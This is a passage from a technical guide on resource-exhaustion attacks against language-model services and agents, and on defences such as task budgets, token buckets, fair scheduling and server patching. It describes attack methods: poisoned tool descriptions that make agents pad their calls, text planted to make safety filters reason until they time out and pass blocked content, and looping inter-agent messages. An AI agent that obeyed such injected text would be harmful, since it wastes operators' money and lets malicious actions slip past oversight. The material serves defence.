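| RL-GOAL, an automated prompt search | Manu and colleagues | Phi-3, an open model | Output compared with the model's context window | 2.7 times on average |
| Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text | Wang and colleagues | Three open models on the researchers' server | Other users' wait for the first token, compared with no attack | 68 to 742 times |

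These factors can't be ranked against each other because some compare the answer's length with the prompt's and others with a normal answer's. ReasoningBomb appears twice, with factors of 287 and 6 to 7 for the same attack. Comparing with the prompt gives large factors even for ordinary requests, such as 20 for a 20-token question with a 400-token answer. If one of ThinkTrap's 20-token prompts produced a 4,096-token answer, the factor would be 205 compared with the prompt but only about 10 compared with a normal 400-token answer.

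The configured output limit can matter more than the attack, because it caps how long a response can get. In Chatter Attack's best result, the normal output was 424 tokens and the limit was 16,384, so the attack could have increased the average length by a factor of at most 38.7. It reached about four fifths of that maximum. Under a limit of 2,000 tokens, the same attack could not have exceeded a factor of 4.7.

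A model that normally writes long answers also looks safer than it is when an attack's output is measured as a multiple of the model's average answer length. In tests by Feiglin and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on ordinary prompts and Claude Sonnet averaged 310. A 5,000-token answer is therefore 2.6 times the average for GPT-5 but 16 times the average for Claude Sonnet.

An attack that multiplies output by a smaller factor can add more work. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Chatter Attack made answers to simple maths problems 12 times as long, adding about 2,600 tokens to each. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, it made them only 2.6 times as long but added more than 9,300 tokens. Operators should plan using the extra tokens, seconds or dollars per request under their service's own limits.

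Fill and Squeeze has the largest factor in the table, but that factor measures waiting time, not tokens. The baseline was a lightly loaded server that responded in a fraction of a second. The same delay on a busier server, where the normal wait is longer, would have given a smaller factor.

The evidence from commercial services is narrower than the table may suggest. In the tests of demanding plain requests, ThinkTrap, ReasoningBomb and Chatter Attack, researchers measured how much commercial models wrote in reply to the test prompts, but not delays for other customers. Li and colleagues kept their queries to commercial services within normal use and ran overload tests only on servers they had permission to test. The measured delays for other users therefore come from the researchers' own servers, most running small open models, and ReasoningBomb's estimate comes from a simulation. These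 conditions are much closer to those at a company running one model on a few accelerators than at a large provider, which has more memory to fill and may enforce quotas that the test servers lacked.

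## Agents, tool calls and safety filters that multiply the work

A cap on answer length limits how much text an attacker can make a model generate in one call, but an agent may call the model dozens of times for one request. If the cap is 2,000 tokens and the agent makes 50 calls, the model can generate 100,000 tokens without exceeding it. The database company Cockroach Labs estimates that an agent can make 10 to 20 model calls for a single task. It also cites an analysis by the research firm Gartner, in which agents needed 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. Those figures describe ordinary use, and a hostile tool, a poisoned document or a bug can push them much higher.

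### How cost grows with each step

As in the kettle example, the application sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the third 6,000. After *n* steps, the total is:

`total input = 2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2`

The model therefore processes 420,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 10.1 million over 100, so five times as many steps require 24 times as many tokens. Elastic's *Why your AI bill tripled while token prices fell 75%* cites an audit of 30 engineering teams in which such repetition made up 62% of the bill for running models.

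The discount for repeated text, called prompt caching, applies when a call begins with the same text as an earlier one. The table uses the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, $8 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. It excludes output costs and any charge for storing the text.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
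| 20 | 420,000 | $3.36 | $0.40 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $80.80 | $3.58 |

With caching, running five times as many steps costs nine times as much, instead of 24 times. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, and after about 80 steps the cached tokens cost more in total than the new ones. The discount disappears if the application changes something near the start of the input, such as a timestamp or the list of tools, or if the cached text expires while a slow tool runs.

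Caching saves prefill work, but the server must still hold the whole history in accelerator memory while it generates each reply. A long task can therefore slow the service for other users even when its bill is small. An application can avoid this by summarising or dropping old steps. If it keeps the history below 20,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.9 million tokens over a hundred steps instead of 10.1 million, though the summary may lose a detail that the agent needs later.

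### Tools that prolong a task

A hostile tool description can make an agent do unnecessary work as well as steal data. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote each tool's argument descriptions and intermediate messages but left its function and final result unchanged. The agent then called the same tool several times and wrote long filler text into each call before it received the real result.

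The tests used 464 queries on six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per model call. Average output rose to between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query, several times that limit. OverThink, the decoy attack described earlier, averaged no more than about 13,000 tokens in the same tests, or about 15,000 when repeated over six tool calls.

The largest increase in output tokens was 658-fold, on Mistral Large, whose average output on one set of tasks rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. Seed-32B produced more tokens under attack, 85,037 on the other set, but this was only a 66-fold increase because it normally produced 1,298. An attacker could cause most of this damage without the automated search that Zhou and colleagues used to refine the wording. A hand-written version of the attack produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens, though it worked less reliably.

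In 76 to 96% of queries, the attack ran as intended and the agent's final answer was still correct, compared with 84 to 100% correct answers without an attack. An operator who checks only final answers would miss most of these attacks. Safety models given the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of them, because only the length of the exchange was harmful.

On a server with eight accelerators, peak KV cache use rose from typically below 1% to 35–74%, and the throughput of other users' ordinary work running at the same time fell by 35–66%.

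All of these tests ran in a simulator with stand-in tools and one tool per task. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, a real open-source agent, using a malicious skill and three commercial models. At list prices, the cost of a request rose by a factor of 2.8 to 14.8, and the most expensive request cost about a dollar. No model wrote more than 5,333 tokens, partly because the models often wrote short programs to produce the filler. Even without an attack, a request used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because a real agent loads long instructions and skill descriptions. This larger baseline also lowers the factor.

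For a company that rents its model, an increase of 3 to 15 times is more realistic than one of 658 times, though that range comes from a single agent program. Caching may reduce the increase further. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the largest rise in input cost for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fall from 5.1 times to 3.1 times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would stay at about 16 times, because cached text made up the same share of the input with and without the attack. In Claude's most expensive run, the victim would also have paid without getting the expected result.

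### Safety filters that reason too long

Many agents run a safety filter before every action, and the filter reads the same web pages, files and messages as the agent. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed text resembling the filter's own checklist in such content. The filter processed the extra items at length as part of its task.

The researchers tuned the text on one open filter model and then tried it on seven others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the eight models, the text made the filter's reasoning 13 to 63 times its normal length. Six earlier attacks, among them OverThink and ReasoningBomb, lengthened it by at most 20% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Decoy puzzles in a web page have little effect because a filter inspects them without trying to solve them.

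The team also attacked filters in working agents. The table compares each result with the same filter's behaviour without an attack.

| Agent | Measure | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping agent | Filter delay | 27.6 times | 131 times |
| Several agents passing messages | Filter delay | 8 times | 148 times |
| Coding agent reading a README file | Reasoning tokens | 25.9 times | 36.3 times |

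The factor of 148 describes a single filter call that took 12 minutes. When four agents shared one filter, the others waited 113 to 146 seconds while it processed the poisoned text, and throughput fell by 23%. In the coding test, the text stayed in the project's files, where it could slow every later session that read them. Zhou and colleagues put the filter time for one coding task at over 59 minutes, up from 138 seconds. The 59-minute figure appears to be the normal time multiplied by the average token increase, so it is better read as a projection than a measurement.

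They also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the false checklist more faithfully. Their own web test casts some doubt on this, since the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of only 7.

ShieldAgent, a filter for desktop agents that was trained to give short verdicts, resisted the attack much better. It normally writes about 170 tokens per check. To make it write 18 times as much, the researchers had to force the model to continue past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who controls only a document can't do. An operator can get similar protection from a filter that returns a label and one sentence, with a hard cap on its output.

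### Messages that keep agents running

*Mobius Injection* (Liang, 2026) describes a message that agents process repeatedly, or pass to each other, with no condition that ends the exchange. The tests covered six agent programs and 12 models. According to Gu and colleagues, one agent made as many as 51 times the usual number of calls. When the attack involved several agents, the time within which 95% of requests finished rose by up to 229 times.

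Both numbers are maximums, and neither measures whether the agents completed their users' tasks. Liang describes the loop as infinite, but the measured factor is finite, so something ended the runs, perhaps a step limit or the end of the test. Operators should find out which limit would stop such a loop in their own system, because many agent programs leave the developer to set one.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack that spreads from agent to agent and blocks them. Zhang and colleagues describe another, LeechHijack, which inserts the attacker's own computing jobs into an agent's work. The victim pays for computation the attacker wants, so the attacker has a reason to keep the extra load small enough to escape notice.

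### Runaway loops and retries

Agents also run up bills without an attacker. In *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports one of the better-documented cases, a small one in which Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, found that a weekend coding session had cost $1,000. The provider had charged a card set to renew automatically.

The marketing-data company Improvado reported overspending for days at about $278 a day. It had written its spending rule into a prompt, where nothing could enforce it, and had set no alert. Removing an access key from a settings file cut the cost to under $2 a day.

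A developer's account, *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, describes a loop among four agents in May 2026. It made 5,080 requests in about 15 hours and used some 400 million input tokens, or roughly 79,000 per request. Nobody else has confirmed the figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Each forwarded message started a new session that loaded all the instructions again. A limit on steps per session would not have stopped the loop, because each session was short and ended normally.

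Reports of larger costs have weaker evidence. *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill* describes an agent that ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service while scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, notes that the story relies on one network operator's write-up and the agent owner's statements. The bill was also for cloud services, not model tokens. The newsletter article *Aaaand It's Gone* cites a Financial Times report of an Amazon project that cost $1.8 million and went 860% over budget before anyone noticed five months later. This shows slow detection, but there is no evidence of a loop.

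The often-repeated story of a loop between two agents that cost $47,000 is not reliable. *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* gives the loop's length as 11 days but lists four weeks of costs, which add up to only about $25,700.

Retries can multiply calls in the same way. If the application, the gateway and the client library each try a failing call four times, one request can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls when the server is already overloaded. Only one of these programs should retry. It should wait about one second before the second attempt, then two, then four, with some random variation so that clients don't all retry at once, and give up after a few attempts. It shouldn't repeat a call that failed because the request was malformed or the budget had run out, since the next attempt will fail too.

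### One budget for the whole task

Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay within the limit on each step and still overload the system, unless something also tracks the total work. The application should therefore set a limit for the whole task when the user's request arrives and count all work towards it, including safety filters, retries and sub-agents (agents that the first one starts to do part of the work).

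Sub-agents must share their parent agent's token budget instead of each receiving a copy. If an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens starts five sub-agents and each gets its own 100,000, the task can use 600,000. If each of those starts five more, the total reaches 3.1 million.

The application also has to reserve money for each call before making it. If it only subtracts the cost afterwards, ten parallel calls can each pass the budget check but together exceed the budget.

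```python
def call_model(task, messages, max_output=1000):
    reserved = price(count_tokens(messages), max_output)
    if not task.budget.reserve(reserved):
        raise TaskStopped("This task has used its budget.")
    reply = model.generate(messages, max_output)
    used = price(reply.input_tokens, reply.output_tokens)
    task.budget.refund(reserved - used)
    return reply
```

The `reserve` function has to check and subtract in one operation, so that two calls can't claim the same money. `max_output` must include hidden reasoning tokens. If a call fails, the code keeps the reservation, because the provider may still charge for the tokens it generated.

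The shop can calculate a sensible budget for its assistant. The first model call reads 3,000 tokens and each tool call adds 500 to the calls that follow, so eight model calls read 38,000 tokens in total. A budget of 40,000 input and 4,000 output tokens would cost at most 12 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol. In the *Beyond Max Tokens* tests, the attack usually still worked under tight caps and used as much of the allowance as it could, so the operator should treat the budget as the likely loss from each attacked task. An attacker can start many tasks, so the service also needs limits per user and for the service as a whole.

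Some legitimate tasks will reach the limit. If the user is paying for the work, the application can save its progress, return a partial answer and ask whether to continue. For anonymous customers, the shop should stop the task.

Other limits catch problems that a budget would catch late or not at all:

- A maximum number of steps stops a loop of cheap calls. It should apply to the whole task, because every new session or sub-agent would otherwise start again from zero.
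- A maximum depth controls how far sub-agents can start others. With five sub-agents at each level, three levels below the first agent already make 156 agents.
- A maximum number of parallel calls protects the accelerators and the databases behind the tools from a sudden burst that the budget would allow.
- A deadline for the task covers time spent waiting, which uses few tokens. When it passes, the application should cancel all calls still in progress. It should also stop any background programs, since agents that operate a computer may leave these running with no end condition, as Zhang and colleagues note.

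Detecting repeated calls can stop a loop well before the budget runs out. The application can compare each tool call with earlier ones in the same task and stop at the third identical call that returns an identical result, with an exception for tools that check on a slow job. An attacker can avoid an exact match by making each call differ in some detail, as the altered tools in *Beyond Max Tokens* did with a counter. The application should therefore also limit how many times a task can call each tool. `track_parcel`, for example, rarely needs more than two calls in one conversation.

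The software that delivers messages between agents should attach to each message the task's number and a count of how many times agents have passed the work on. It should discard the message when the count reaches a limit. The agents' models must not be able to change either value. This would have stopped the 400-million-token loop, in which every session looked new.

Billing alerts are too slow to replace these controls. Kelly notes that Amazon's budget tool updates at most three times a day, while an agent's loop runs in seconds.

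### When the safety filter times out

An operator has to decide in advance what happens if the safety filter doesn't respond in time. The application can let the action through unchecked (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

Zhou and colleagues tested their web shopping agent with a 30-second timeout on filter checks, first allowing and then blocking actions whose checks timed out. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks. Under attack, it completed six when timeouts allowed actions and three when timeouts blocked them. With so few tasks, the difference between five and six means little. But in one of the six, the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order while ten of its eleven filter checks timed out. When timeouts blocked actions, the application blocked 34 of 55 actions.

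Failing closed and failing open cause very different losses, although the researchers conclude that the attacker wins either way. A customer whose order fails can try again or phone the shop, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. Failing open also lets an attacker choose when the filter is off, because the same page can contain both text that exhausts the filter and an instruction it would have blocked. In the test with several agents, the filter used up its token limit and then passed malicious content it would normally have stopped.

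Refusing is therefore the better default for any action that spends money, changes data or sends information out. Letting an action through is defensible when ordinary code already limits the harm. The appliance shop could decide as follows:

| What the filter was checking | What happens after a timeout |
|---|---|
| A product review from `search_help` | The application drops the review and continues without it |
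| A call to `look_up_order` | The call proceeds, because the tool returns only the customer's own orders |
| A call to `issue_refund` | The application refuses and tells the customer how to reach staff |
| A finished answer | The customer sees the relevant help article instead |

Dropping the review is often the most useful response, because it removes the text that caused the delay and lets the customer's request continue. The application shouldn't send the same text to the filter again, because that would only repeat the work. It should log which document caused the timeout so someone can inspect it.

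A shorter timeout also reduces the damage. The web filter normally needed 1.3 seconds per step, so a five-second limit would leave room for ordinary variation and waste a sixth as much time as a 30-second limit. The right limit depends on how much the filter slows in heavy traffic, because too short a limit would block honest customers at those times. If several agents share the filter, capping the number of slots one task can occupy keeps a single poisoned document from holding up everyone else.

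## Setting limits on tokens, requests and spending

Many services limit how many requests each user can send per minute. This limit is simple to enforce but controls the load poorly. At 60 requests a minute, a user whose answers average 600 tokens makes the model generate 36,000 tokens a minute. If every answer runs to 16,000 tokens, the same limit allows 960,000.

A request limit can also reject requests that the server has capacity to handle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, replayed traffic from a public chatbot site on a small server. With a limit of five requests per client per minute, the server processed about 340 tokens a second, compared with 777 without a limit. Raising the limit to 30 increased throughput to 747, but the busiest clients slowed everyone else down again.

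### Token buckets and reservations

A limit on tokens follows the load more closely. The usual method is the token bucket, which network engineers used long before language models existed. Each user has an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, the capacity:

`allowance = min(capacity, allowance + refill rate × seconds since the last update)`

Each request subtracts the amount it uses from the allowance. If too little is left, the request waits or the gateway refuses it. The capacity limits the size of a burst, and the refill rate limits average use over the long run. With a capacity of 100,000 tokens and a refill of 600 a second, nobody can use more than 136,000 tokens in any minute.

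As with the budget for a whole task, the gateway reserves the maximum output when a request starts and returns the unused part when the answer ends. Suppose the maximum is 16,000 tokens and, for simplicity, the bucket counts only output. Six requests can start at once, which reserves 96,000 tokens and leaves 4,000. If each answer uses its full reservation, the bucket takes 20 seconds to refill enough for a seventh request, and later ones can start about every 27 seconds. When an ordinary answer of 600 tokens ends, the gateway returns 15,400 tokens, and the bucket refills the other 600 in a second. An ordinary user can therefore average up to 60 requests a minute in the long run, while someone who always uses the maximum can average just over two.

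Reservations sometimes delay honest users too. The seventh request may have to wait even if the first six will use only 3,600 tokens in total. An application that needs only short answers can avoid this by setting a lower maximum per request. If each request reserves 2,000 tokens, 50 can start at once.

A real bucket should also count input tokens. At the prices given earlier, an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so a gateway that limits spending can deduct five units for each output token and one for each input token. If several copies of the gateway are running, they must share each user's allowance, because ten separate buckets would let a user spend ten times as much.

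### Six layers of limits

Each kind of limit leaves a gap that another has to cover. The table shows how the appliance shop might set limits for its assistant, from a single message up to the whole service.

| Limit | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | 2,000 tokens per message and 8,000 per model call | Short questions that lead to long answers |
| Output and reasoning | 1,000 tokens per model call, including hidden reasoning | Many calls at the same time |
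| Requests in progress | Two per visitor | Steady use all day |
| Tokens per user | A bucket of 100,000 that refills at 10 a second | Tools that charge a fee per call |
| Spending per customer | $1 a day, including the courier's fees | Many fake customers |
| The whole service | $300 a day | No further spending, but honest customers lose the assistant too |

The input limit has to cover everything the model reads, including tool results and conversation history. The $1 limit allows eight tasks that each use the full 12-cent budget calculated earlier, if they incur no courier fees.

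For the shop, a user and a customer are usually the same person. But a company that sells access to a model may have customers with hundreds of users and keys, and each customer's spending limit has to cover all of them together. The shop is itself such a customer of its model provider, which treats all of the shop's visitors as one account. A single visitor could therefore use up the shop's allowance for everyone unless the shop sets its own limits per visitor.

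If the daily budget resets at midnight and an attacker uses up the $300 by five past, the assistant stays closed for almost 24 hours. The shop can use a bucket for money as well, with a small capacity and a refill of $12.50 an hour, so that service resumes soon after the attack ends. The provider's spending cap is a useful backstop, but the shop should check whether it stops requests or only sends a warning.

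The number of queued actions also needs a limit, as OWASP recommends. If a request would still be queued when the customer's browser times out, it is better to refuse it immediately and tell the customer when to try again.

### Fair scheduling

These limits control how much each user can consume, but they don't decide whose request goes next when the server is full. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, someone who sends a thousand of them delays everyone behind them. To prevent this, an operator could give each customer a fixed share of the hardware. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed shares often leave capacity idle, so many systems let customers share the hardware and only make sure that none is starved of it.

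The Virtual Token Counter (VTC), a method from Sheng and colleagues, shares a server among clients by keeping a counter for each one. When the server admits a request, it adds the number of input tokens to that client's counter. It then adds to the counter for each output token the model generates (two per token in the researchers' tests). Whenever there is room for another request, the server picks the oldest one from the client with the lowest counter. A client that sends a flood of requests soon has a high counter and has to wait, while someone with an occasional question gets an answer almost immediately. The server doesn't need to predict how long any answer will be.

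When a client returns after a quiet period, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. Without this rule, a client could stay quiet for a day and then monopolise the server until its counter caught up with the others.

In one test of VTC, one client used less than half of the server's capacity while another kept raising its request rate until its demand exceeded half. The first client's response time hardly changed. VTC doesn't reject requests, and it gives unused capacity to clients with requests waiting, so the server processed as many tokens as it did without a fairness rule.

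Sheng and colleagues also prove a limit on unfairness. If two clients both have requests waiting the whole time, the difference in the service they receive never exceeds:

`2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × pool size in tokens)`

For the company in the earlier load calculation, with room for 977,000 tokens and an output weight of 2, that is 3.9 million weighted tokens, or about 43 seconds of ordinary work for its server. One client can therefore get well ahead of another for a short time, but the gap doesn't keep growing during a flood.

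The guarantee applies to each client, so an attacker with 99 accounts can take 99% of a server shared with one honest customer. Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications*, similarly criticize VTC for giving abusive and honest users equal service and never blocking anyone. Their system, FairServe, sets a separate limit for each application and enforces it only when the server is overloaded. It also measures service relative to an application's typical request, because 1,000 tokens may complete a chat answer but only a small part of a document summary.

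Later schedulers changed what the server measures. VTC doesn't account for the computation saved by reusing cached text. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) does, and reports up to 2.87 times VTC's throughput. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that clients with equal token counts can have very different delays, and that many short requests use the hardware differently from a few long ones. Its scheduler keeps one counter for user experience and another for hardware use, with reported throughput up to 1.3 times VTC's. But it relies on predictions of output length, which would probably be too low for a prompt designed to cause an unexpectedly long answer.

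The newest of these systems, Duru, was built for agents, whose delays add up over many model calls. It estimates how long each task would have taken on its own and gives priority to the tasks furthest behind their fair share (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*). Compared with existing systems, Duru reduced the slowdown at the 99th percentile by 44.4% on average, while its throughput ranged from 92 to 127% of theirs. Each task gets its own fair share, so a user who starts ten tasks is entitled to ten shares unless the service also limits tasks per user.

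The shop can't change the scheduler on its provider's servers, but it can choose the order in which it sends requests. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering requests with sending them as they arrived. Taking turns between short and long requests improved the 90th-percentile response time of short ones by 32% and made long ones 17% slower. Favouring short requests improved their response time by only 27% and made long ones 116% slower.

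### Hard caps and requests for brevity

An operator can also try to make the model write less. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues rank the methods for doing this by what each one guarantees.

| Method | How it works | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The server stops generating at a set number of tokens | No answer exceeds the cap |
| Statistical stopping rule | The server ends the reasoning when more of it is unlikely to help | A limited risk of error, under stated assumptions |
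| Learned brevity | Training or a change to the weights makes the model's reasoning shorter | Shorter answers in tests, but no maximum |
| Instruction to be brief | The prompt asks for concise reasoning | None |

The softer methods can save many tokens in ordinary use. CoT-Valve, which adjusts a model's weights, shortened reasoning on primary-school maths problems from 741 to 225 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. A simple instruction to reason concisely cut responses by about 48%, with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. But an attacker's text can contradict the instruction, and a model trained to be brief may still write at length in response to a prompt designed to make it do so. Most of these methods have no published test against such an attacker.

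A service can use both. A model that answers briefly reaches the cap less often, so fewer honest customers get incomplete answers, and the cap still applies when an answer runs long.

### Capping the work instead of the results

A cap protects a stage of processing only if it takes effect before the heavy computation. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap on what enters a stage from a cap on what leaves it. They cite a test in which attacks made an image detector report between 152 and 300 objects. Lowering the maximum number of reported objects to 10 reduced this to between 6 and 8. But the detector applied the maximum after comparing all its candidates, so the lower maximum benefited only the programs that used the results, and the test doesn't show that the detector itself did any less work.

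Capping a language model's output tokens limits the work of decoding, but limiting the work of prefill requires a cap on input tokens. The inference server has to enforce the output cap, because if a gateway only stops forwarding the answer, the server can keep generating it.

Tools can have the same problem. The shop's rewritten `look_up_order` returns at most 20 rows, but the database may have to find and sort all the matching orders first. The two-second timeout limits that work.

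### Why a detector can't replace a cap

Another approach is to detect and refuse prompts that would use too much computation. Liu and colleagues tested this against their ReasoningBomb prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the target. The input detector combined a test for unnatural text with GPT-4o's judgment of whether the prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. It missed 99.8% of the attacks. A second detector, which checked the first 2,000 tokens of the output, missed 98.7%, and the two together missed 98.4%.

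The same detectors caught every prompt from two older attacks, Engorgio and AutoDoS, and the input detector raised no false alarms on ordinary questions or competition maths problems, so they are useful against crude attacks. The test covered only one target model and two detectors, and better detectors may exist, but malicious prompts that read like hard puzzles will always be difficult to distinguish from genuine ones.

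A cap works without having to tell attackers from honest users. Gu and colleagues point out that attackers can keep exploiting a detector's errors until it fails, whereas a cap restricts honest users who need more than it allows, and the operator decides how many users that affects.

Attacks still do some damage when output is capped. Liu and colleagues also ran their simulation, in which attacks made up 10% of requests, with three output caps, each below 32,000 tokens.

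| Output cap (tokens) | Attack's share of computing time | Fall in throughput for other users |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The simulated server handled one request at a time, so a real server that batches requests and has spare memory would probably lose less. But a cap one eighth as high reduced the loss by less than half, so a service also has to limit how many such requests each user can send.

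### Cut-off answers

Liu and colleagues warn that very low caps are often impractical for reasoning models because they cut off legitimate work. A model may use its whole allowance on hidden reasoning, leaving the customer to pay for an empty answer. If the server allows it, the operator should set a separate, lower limit on reasoning so that some tokens remain for the answer.

The application should check why each answer ended. If an answer reached the cap, the application can mark it as incomplete, offer to continue, and count the continuation towards the same allowance. The application must never run a tool call that the cap has cut off, because the missing part could change what the call does.

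A limit on requests can stop a task partway, as well as cut off an answer. Khan and colleagues studied a day of traffic from Microsoft's Copilot, with millions of requests in 34 applications, and found that about 27% of requests involved more than one model call. When a limit interrupted one of these requests, the user got no response and the work already done was lost, which could waste more than 30,000 tokens. It is better to check the user's allowance before a task starts, reserve the task's whole budget and let it finish.

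### What a shared limit costs anonymous users

Per-user limits work badly against an attacker with many identities. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the image-recognition service described earlier, in which a small model on a device sends difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. The study simulated the cloud queue using processing times from a real accelerator. The service had 12 honest logged-in clients, 13 honest anonymous clients and 25 attackers, who each posed as ten anonymous clients. Each false identity sent few enough requests to stay below the per-client limit.

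The table gives the 99th percentile of response times, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, for requests that the service accepted.

| Defence | Logged-in clients | All honest clients | Honest anonymous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per client | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in clients | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Both, with reserved places in the queue | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
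| The same, with a shared limit on anonymous requests | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The per-client limit alone had almost no effect. Priority protected logged-in users but made anonymous clients wait much longer. Only the shared limit made responses fast for both groups, and it did so by refusing half of the legitimate anonymous requests.

The attackers sent 25 requests a second to the cloud and the honest anonymous clients sent about six, while the shared bucket refilled at about 15 a second. It could therefore accept only about half of the requests, and it could not distinguish honest ones from the attackers'. In a similar test, raising the refill to 32 a second cut refusals to about 3%, but the 99th-percentile latency for honest clients went back up to 1.5 seconds.

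Refusals had fairly mild consequences in this service because the client still had the small model's answer. The researchers estimate that accuracy for honest clients fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. A chat service that refuses a request may have nothing else to offer unless it can switch to a cheaper model or show a help article. The simulated cloud server processed one image at a time, so the exact delays won't apply to a language-model server that batches requests.

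Logged-in clients had fast responses in every version with priority, so a service has good reason to encourage customers to log in. But the study assumed that no attacker had an account. If accounts are free, an attacker can create them in bulk, as with the 15,000 accounts that OpenAI linked to one campaign. At the shop's limit of $1 per customer, 300 fake accounts could use up the whole $300 a day.

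The shop can make this harder by trusting accounts more if they would cost more to fake. For example, it could let anonymous visitors and new accounts share $100 of the daily budget and reserve $200 for customers who have received an order. An attacker would then have to buy 200 appliances to use up the $200. Honest new customers would still lose access to the assistant during an attack, but they could read the help articles or phone.

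Checking identity documents or phone numbers also makes fake accounts more expensive, but it reduces privacy. *STAR* (2026) notes that limits based on identity let a service link all of a person's requests, which matters if they ask an AI about their health. It proposes a limiter that counts requests anonymously, using a protected area of the processor.

### Setting limits from real usage

An operator should base limits on what honest users do. In the Copilot data, 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, but the busiest sent up to 10,000. In one application, only about 20% of users sent less than one request every ten minutes, while in others more than 80% did, so a single limit would be too strict for some applications and too loose for others.

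Token use varied just as much. Requests that needed one model call averaged about 5,000 input tokens and 137 output tokens. Those that needed 11 to 20 calls averaged 51,000 input tokens, but made up only 0.5% of requests. A limit of 50,000 input tokens per request would stop many of these longer tasks, even though it is about ten times the average for single-call requests.

The operator can start by using a few weeks of logs to calculate the 99th percentile of input, output and total cost for each kind of task. A cap at that level would still affect one request in a hundred, or 8,640 a day at ten requests a second, so most services will want to add some headroom. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues set the refill for each client at 1.5 times the honest rate and the shared refill at 1.3 times. On traffic without attacks, the limiter refused 2.8% of logged-in clients' requests with a bucket capacity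 of four requests per client, and less than 1.5% with a capacity of five.

The logs may contain attacks or runaway agents, which would raise the percentiles. Calculating each user's typical usage before comparing users prevents a few very heavy accounts from determining the limit for everyone. The operator should also review a sample of the requests above the proposed cap, because long answers may be among the most valuable the service produces.

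Before enforcing a new limit, the gateway can spend a week only recording the requests it would have refused. If those requests include ordinary work by paying customers, the operator can raise the limit for that task or let those customers ask for a higher one. The operator needs to recheck the limits whenever the service changes its model. A new model may split text into more tokens or reason for longer, so a cap that responses rarely reached could start cutting off thousands of answers a day.

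## Securing inference servers, gateways and API keys

Limits on tokens and spending protect a service only if every request has to pass through them. An attacker can get around them by reaching the inference server directly, crashing it with a single request, or stealing the API key to which model usage is billed.

### Why inference servers are exposed

An inference server does more than run a model. If the model accepts images or audio, the server decodes files uploaded by strangers, using large libraries in which a small error can corrupt memory. It also loads model files from third parties, some of which include code. When several processes share the work, they may exchange data as pickles, a Python format that can contain code that runs when a program loads the data.

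Developers designed many of these servers for a private network where they could trust every client. vLLM doesn't require an API key by default, and giving the server an internal address doesn't fully protect it. According to vuln.today's *Vllm*, a list of the program's known flaws, versions before 0.32.0 let any web page send requests to the server and read the replies. If an employee on the company network opened a hostile page, the page's author could have used the model freely.

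Setting an API key doesn't protect every endpoint on the server either. vLLM's `/tokenize` endpoint, which splits text into tokens, doesn't require the key. In some versions before 0.31.0, anyone who could reach that endpoint could exhaust the memory of a server running the MOSS-Audio model.

### Flaws in vLLM during 2026

By 28 October 2026, vuln.today listed 113 vLLM flaws. The count partly reflects how many people examine a popular open-source program, so it doesn't show that vLLM is less safe than its rivals. The table lists six flaws from 2026 that operators should know about.

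| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 | The server accepts images, and its JPEG 2000 decoder has a second flaw | Attacker's code runs |
| CVE-2026-4944 | 0.14.1 named | Probably 0.18.0 | The operator loads a malicious NemotronVL or KimiK25 model | Attacker's code runs |
| CVE-2026-34756 | 0.1.0 to before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 | The client can set the number of answers | Server runs out of memory |
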